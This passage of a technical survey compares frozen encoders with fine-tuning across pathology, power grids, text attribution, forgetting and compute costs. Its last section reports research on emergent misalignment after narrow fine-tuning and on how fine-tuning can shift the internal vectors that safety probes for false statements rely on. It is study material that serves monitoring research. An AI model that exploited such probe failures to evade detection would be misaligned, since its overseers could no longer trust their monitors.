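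These results seem to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning lost more accuracy than probing when the data changed. Here the probe on H-optimus-0 lost 0.13 on new tumour types, while LoRA lost only 0.02. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, probing does better when the frozen features already suit the task. That condition probably didn't hold here, because the probes did poorly even on familiar tumours.

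LoRA and the probes also differed in more than whether the encoder's weights changed. Ammeling and colleagues varied the colour, sharpness and orientation of the training images for LoRA, but not for the probes. Those variations resemble some of the differences between laboratories and scanners, so they may account for part of LoRA's advantage on new tumours. For most encoders, the probe also received only one summary vector for a whole patch of tissue, although the answer depended on the cell at its centre. A readout given the vectors for each part of the image might have done much better, as the MIV-head did on aircraft.

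In a second comparison, Ammeling and colleagues varied the amount of training data. These results are harder to use because the paper prints the same linear-probe scores for two different datasets, presumably by mistake.

### Power grids

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for a frozen encoder in *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*. They wanted one representation of an electrical grid that could serve several kinds of calculation. They trained an encoder on 6,866 operating states of 67 groups of grids, hiding some of the data about each grid and predicting it from the encoder's vectors. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor for each of four tasks.

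One task was to predict whether a grid's generators would stay synchronised after a fault. Under matched training conditions, accuracy with the frozen encoder was within 0.8 percentage points of accuracy with a fully adapted one. The new task also required information absent from the encoder's input, such as the fault's location and duration, which the predictor received separately.

Little in the encoder's training or design pushed it to discard information. Pre-training rewarded it for keeping the grid's layout, equipment and operating state. It turned 81 input numbers for each connection point into 192 and kept a separate vector for every connection point and line, so it had to compress far less than an image encoder that summarises a whole tissue patch in one vector.

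The predictors were also much more complex than linear probes. The one for stability used two layers of attention over all the grid's vectors. Another, which calculated voltages and power flows, had about 2.5 million trainable weights. It started from estimates based on physical equations and corrected its answer in four further rounds of calculation. On a grid with 70,000 connection points, its average error in voltage angle was only 0.108°, but much of that accuracy may come from the equations. Some of the grids that were new to the stability predictor had also appeared in the encoder's training, so tests on them don't measure how well the encoder handles unfamiliar grids.

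### Identifying which model wrote a text

In text attribution, the classes keep changing. A system that identifies which language model wrote a text needs a new class whenever someone releases a new model. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, propose a method called RidgeFT for this. It first fine-tunes a text encoder on the initial set of writers and then freezes it. Adding a new writer takes three steps:

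1. Rescale the encoder's vectors to shrink the directions in which texts by the same writer vary most, since these often reflect topic or length.
2. Multiply the result by a fixed random matrix and replace negative values with zero, which gives 4,096 nonlinear features z after normalisation.
3. Compute a linear readout on these features directly, by ridge regression.

The readout's weights are

W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

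where A adds up the products zzᵀ over all texts, and B contains the sum of z for each writer. Both give each writer equal total weight, however many texts there are. The system can store these sums and delete the old texts, because a new writer only adds new terms. This works only while the encoder stays fixed, since changing it would make the stored sums obsolete.

The main test used six classes of writer, one human and five language models. Sun and colleagues started with five classes and then added the sixth. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that the system finds with how often it is right when it assigns a text to that class. RidgeFT averaged 0.886 over all six classes, 0.037 higher than the best competing method. On the new class it scored 0.804, which was 0.107 higher than the best competitor.

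Part of this success comes from the readout. In one test with only 20% of the new writer's texts, weighting the classes equally raised F1 on the new class from 0.760 to 0.878 with the same frozen encoder. The competing methods also had few or none of the old texts to work with, so the result supports freezing when the old data are gone, but it doesn't show that a frozen encoder matches one retrained on everything.

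The encoder's fine-tuning had already involved telling writers apart, which gave it a further advantage because the new class required a similar distinction. Sun and colleagues warn that a frozen encoder may lack the cues needed for later models that differ more from the initial ones, and they suggest updating it from time to time. Their main tests used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results give little indication of how soon an update would be necessary.

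### Comparing the applied cases

Freezing worked for grids and text but not for dividing cells, and two differences between the cases seem important. The grid and text encoders had been trained to keep the kind of information that the new tasks needed, and their readouts were nonlinear functions of the frozen vectors. The pathology probes were linear, and an encoder trained to describe tissue in general may not make the state of one cell easy to read. Pre-training on the right kind of data doesn't explain the difference, because the probes did badly even on pathology encoders that had trained on up to two billion pieces of tissue images.

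These differences occur together, so the four reports can't show how much each contributes. The gaps of 0.8 points on grids and 0.22 in AUROC on tumours also don't measure the same thing, because the readouts, tasks and scores differ. Reports on single systems are weaker evidence too, because researchers who propose a method usually choose the competitors and put more effort into tuning their own design.

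More informative tests would vary the encoder and the readout separately on the same data. For dividing cells, researchers could train an attention readout on the frozen vectors for each part of the image, with the same image variations used with LoRA. If this readout matched LoRA's performance, that would show that the frozen encoder had kept the necessary information. For power grids, a linear readout on the same frozen vectors would show how much the large predictors contribute to performance.

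## What adapting the representation costs

Adapting the encoder greatly improved results on some tasks, such as recognising dividing cells, but those scores don't reflect most of the drawbacks. An adapted encoder can overfit a small training set and needs more computation and storage. It can also become worse at earlier tasks, or break other systems that use its vectors.

### Overfitting

*Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed and trainable word embeddings. Each word started with a pre-trained static vector, which was either kept fixed or updated during meta-training on one set of topics. In 5-way, 5-shot episodes on new topics, updating the vectors lowered accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons. Several of the drops were negligible, but on Amazon product reviews the accuracy of one version of MAML fell from 47.2% to 31.0%.

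Bao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in vocabulary. About 61% of the words in the Amazon test topics never occurred in the training topics. If "laptop" occurs in training and "tablet" does not, training can move "laptop" away from "tablet", although the two started close together. Fine-tuning distorts image features in a similar way.

Their remedy is to adapt how much each word counts and leave its vector alone. A text's representation is the weighted sum

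φ(x) = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the fixed vector of word i. A small network computes the weights αᵢ from two statistics: how rare the word is in general, and how strongly it points to one class in the support set. Across six collections, this reached 60.1% in one-shot episodes, compared with 52.6% when rarity alone set the weights. Accuracy fell to 54.8% when the small network also received the word vectors, because it could then overfit to particular words.

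The drawback is that a weighted sum of static vectors carries little information about word order. Replacing them with vectors from the language model BERT, which depend on the whole sentence, raised one-shot accuracy from 67.1% to 70.1% on identifying how two named things are related. It did not help on news headlines, where keywords are usually enough.

A recent image experiment also favours freezing when labels are scarce. Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, fine-tuned a whole CLIP image encoder on 200 photographs from an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned encoder was 3 to 8 points less accurate than a linear probe, which had only 51,300 weights to fit, compared with tens of millions in the encoder. The researchers fixed the training settings in advance, so a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have narrowed the gap.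 But finding better settings requires held-out labels, and few can be spared from 200 photographs covering 100 classes.

### Computation and memory

The forward pass requires one multiplication for each weight matrix. Training adds a backward pass, which requires two more: one to send the gradient to the layer below and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the 

last of these for the frozen matrices. A linear probe skips both backward multiplications for them, and it needs only one forward pass per example if the developer stores the resulting vectors.

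The difference in memory is larger. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) count 16 bytes for each trained weight: four for the weight itself, four for its gradient and eight for the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen weight needs only two bytes. The table applies these figures to a language model with seven billion weights and a LoRA adapter 1% as large.

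| Method | Large multiplications per matrix | Memory for weights and optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 14 GB |
| LoRA | 2 | 15 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 112 GB |

These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. LoRA must also store them, so its measured peak memory was lower by about 40% for small batches and 15% for large ones. LoRA also processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning, despite the skipped multiplications. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to the adapters' extra operations and to using a public software library that they had not optimised.

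LoRA can also need more data than full fine-tuning. When the model trained on raw Python code, the best LoRA version solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning had reached 21.8% after four billion. LoRA is therefore mainly useful when memory is short, and it may require longer training.

Putting a task's examples in the prompt requires no training, but it adds computation to every query. If the examples take up 2,000 tokens and a query takes 100, processing the examples each time makes the input 21 times as long. The system can instead store the keys and values that attention computed for the examples, but this takes memory. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B (32 layers of width 4,096), they take up about half a megabyte per token at two bytes per number, or about 1 GB for all the examples.

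Test-time training, which fits an adapter to each new task, takes more computation at the start than prompting. If the practice tasks contain 200,000 tokens, training a LoRA adapter on them once takes about as much computation as reading a 2,000-token prompt 200 times. That can be worthwhile for one hard puzzle, or for a task with many later queries if the adapter replaces the prompt. Using fewer practice examples reduces the computation but probably also the benefit.

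### Storing 1,000 tasks

The choice of method matters even more for storage. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ten-class tasks for the seven-billion-weight model and stores each number in two bytes. A linear readout on vectors of width 4,096 has 10 × 4,096 + 10 = 40,970 weights. The readouts and adapters also need one shared 14 GB copy of the model.

| Stored for each task | Weights per task | Size per task | Total for 1,000 tasks |
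|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | 40,970 | 82 KB | 14.1 GB |
| Adapter, 1% of the model | 70 million | 140 MB | 154 GB |
| Adapter of rank 256 | 640 million | 1.3 GB | 1,294 GB |
| Full model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14,000 GB |

The third row matters because small adapters are not always good enough. Biderman and colleagues found that ranks of 16 to 64 tended to fall short for programming, so they recommend rank 256 when memory allows. The saving over full models is about 11-fold at rank 256, compared with 91-fold for the smaller adapters.

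Readouts also save computation when many tasks use the same input. A frozen encoder can process a document once and pass the resulting vector to all 1,000 readouts. With 1,000 adapters, the document generally needs a separate pass for each task, because each adapter changes the encoder's internal vectors.

### Meta-training on large images

Methods such as CNAPs adapt their features to a new task in one forward pass, so most of the computation moves to meta-training. Each training step has to keep the activations for the whole support set in memory, and that set can contain 1,000 images. Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* that the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of images and to the square of their width. Increasing the width from 84 to 224 pixels therefore takes about seven times as much memory.

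Their method, LITE, relies on the fact that many meta-learners add up a contribution eₙ from each support image. With e for the sum, φ for the weights in training and L′ for the derivative of the loss with respect to e, the gradient is

L′(e) Σ deₙ/dφ

LITE computes e from all N images but includes only H randomly chosen images in the second sum, then multiplies the result by N/H. With N = 1,000 and H = 40, each chosen image counts 25 times. The estimate is right on average, and LITE doesn't have to store activations for the other 960 images.

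With LITE, Simple CNAPs trained in about 20 hours on one 16 GB GPU, while CrossTransformers had needed seven days on eight GPUs. LITE's gradient is noisier than the exact one. On small images, where the exact gradient fitted in memory, LITE scored 63.6% on Meta-Dataset and exact training scored 68.4%. But LITE also made it feasible to train on large images, which raised its score to 73.9%.

Bronskill and colleagues also timed how long models took to adapt to a new task, which was to recognize a person's belongings after learning from a few videos. Simple CNAPs took 2.9 seconds per task and classified 91.8% of single-object videos correctly. A linear head on a frozen encoder of the same type took 140 seconds and classified 85.9% correctly. The head took that long because it was trained for 50 steps, and the operation counts suggest that the program ran the images through the encoder again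 at each step. Storing the encoder's output vectors after the first pass would save most of that time.

The fast method, Simple CNAPs, is weak on unfamiliar kinds of task. It did poorly at reporting the position or orientation of a small white shape, which is quite different from naming an object. Fine-tuning a large encoder, in some cases for up to 20,000 steps per task, gave the highest score on the group of benchmarks that included this test.

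### Forgetting

Training the encoder on a new task can damage the old readouts, and researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Adding a new readout to a frozen encoder cannot cause this damage.

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, either on billions of tokens of raw text or on a smaller set of questions with answers. They measured learning on new problems and retention on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA of rank 256, except that the retention score for programming questions comes from LoRA of rank 64. The learning scores are the best reached during training, and the retention scores do not always come from the same point in training.

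| Training data | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Retained, full | Retained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Programming questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA clearly balanced learning and forgetting better than full fine-tuning on programming questions, where at rank 256 it learned as much and forgot less. Full fine-tuning had the better balance in mathematics, where it learned at least as much as LoRA while forgetting about as much.

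Later work supports the finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but with exceptions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain the difference. But at large learning rates, LoRA forgot more. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA had a higher forgetting score than full fine-tuning in one comparison where both reached about 93% accuracy (6.6 versus 5.3), and a lower score in another (0.4 versus 2.7).

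The same paper describes a method that reduces forgetting by training only part of each weight matrix. The method splits each matrix into components, orders them by strength, and trains a group from the middle. In the first comparison, this lowered the forgetting score to 2.1 and slightly raised accuracy, but the developer has to choose where the group starts.

Another remedy penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about four percentage points of accuracy that ordinary LoRA lost. Stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning. The method also needs data that represent the old skills, and worked better when those data were broader.

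### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

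They explain this by how far the model's outputs move from those of the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Suppose a model has to indicate whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer when it is. Shown a 4, the original model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Removing "7" and rescaling the others gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.22 from the original. Supervised training to always answer "2" would be just as correct, but the divergence would be 1.61.

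In a small network trained on this digit task, the divergence of the original model's outputs from the fine-tuned model's, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the hidden vectors explained 52% to 55%, and changes in the weights 34% to 58%, so the distance a representation moves is a rather poor guide to what the model has lost. In the language models, output divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

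When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to keep its outputs as close as possible to the original's, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the benefit does not require reinforcement learning. Such labels are easy to calculate for ten digits but not for open-ended text. Reinforcement learning avoids that calculation but uses much more computation. It also depends on the model sometimes getting the new task right, so it may make little progress on a rule whose answers the original model almost never gives.

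### Stored vectors and old readouts

An encoder often has several users. One team may have stored vectors from it for millions of documents, while another has trained spam filters on the encoder's vectors. Updating the encoder can break both systems, even if the new version is better.

Suppose the original encoder gives the four toy objects the coordinates (c, s), for colour and shape, and a fine-tuned version gives (s, c). Both versions carry the same information, but the old "dax" head, c − ½, now receives shape in place of colour and classifies the blue square as a dax. If a search system keeps the old document vectors but encodes queries with the new encoder, a query for red things returns squares.

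The direct remedy is to recompute every vector and refit every readout. Recomputing the vectors for 100 million documents of 500 tokens each with a seven-billion-weight encoder takes about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 20 days on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. The owner must also have kept the documents and the training labels. During the changeover, the collection contains both old and new vectors, and Meng and colleagues found that mixing just two coordinate systems noticeably reduced what a shared readout could learn.

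Backward-compatible training tries to avoid the recomputation. The developer keeps the old head w_old fixed and trains the new encoder φ_new and its own head w_new on the combined loss

loss(w_new, φ_new) + λ · loss(w_old, φ_new)

The second term is small only if the old head still classifies the new vectors correctly. Each class therefore has to stay in the region that the old head assigns to it, so new queries can be compared with old stored vectors. In the toy example, the term would stop the encoder from swapping colour and shape.

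The penalty protects only the features the old head uses. The "dax" head ignores the shape coordinate s, so the new encoder could reverse s without any penalty, and another team's shape readout would fail. Penalising the squared distance ‖φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)‖² for every input protects all readouts, since the score of a readout with weights w can then change by at most ‖w‖ times the unsquared distance. It also leaves the encoder less room to improve. With either penalty, documents stored under the old encoder gain none of the new encoder's distinctions until someone re-encodes them.

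LoRA is a simpler solution if the developer keeps the adapter separate from the original weights. Switching the adapter off restores the old vectors exactly, but a system that needs both the old and the adapted vectors has to run the encoder twice on each input.

### Behaviour outside the task

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a language model behaves elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with one to 32 billion parameters. Six were fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance and became misaligned more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another was fine-tuned only on number sequences and came to favour cats.

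Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the internal vectors at the first five tokens. This average difference contained clear information about the training topic. When they amplified it and added it to the vectors of the model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with investment tips. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general training topic for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked them but could question the models 50 times.

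The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. Removing it made three small models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data reduced the shift considerably, even at one part to ten. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also learned the intended facts less well. Weaker traces don't prove that the behaviour is back to normal, and Minder and colleagues warn that other side effects may remain.

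These shifts matter for safety monitoring, where developers fit linear probes to a model's internal vectors to detect, for example, false statements. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every input's representation, every score from a probe with weights w changes by w·δ, and a new threshold corrects this. If fine-tuning changes the representations of different inputs in different ways, the probe needs new weights.

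Minder and colleagues did not test old probes on their fine-tuned models. They cite earlier studies in which some directions linked to behaviour stayed the same between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so some probes may still work after fine-tuning. They also found little or no trace after broad chat training, which suggests that narrow training is the greater risk to probes. Lampinen and colleagues, however, saw a probe's classifications reverse within a conversation, with no change in weights. A developer who relies on probes should therefore test them again after each round of fine-tuning and refit them if necessary. That takes new labelled examples, which are hardest to collect for the rare and harmful behaviour that the probes are meant to catch.
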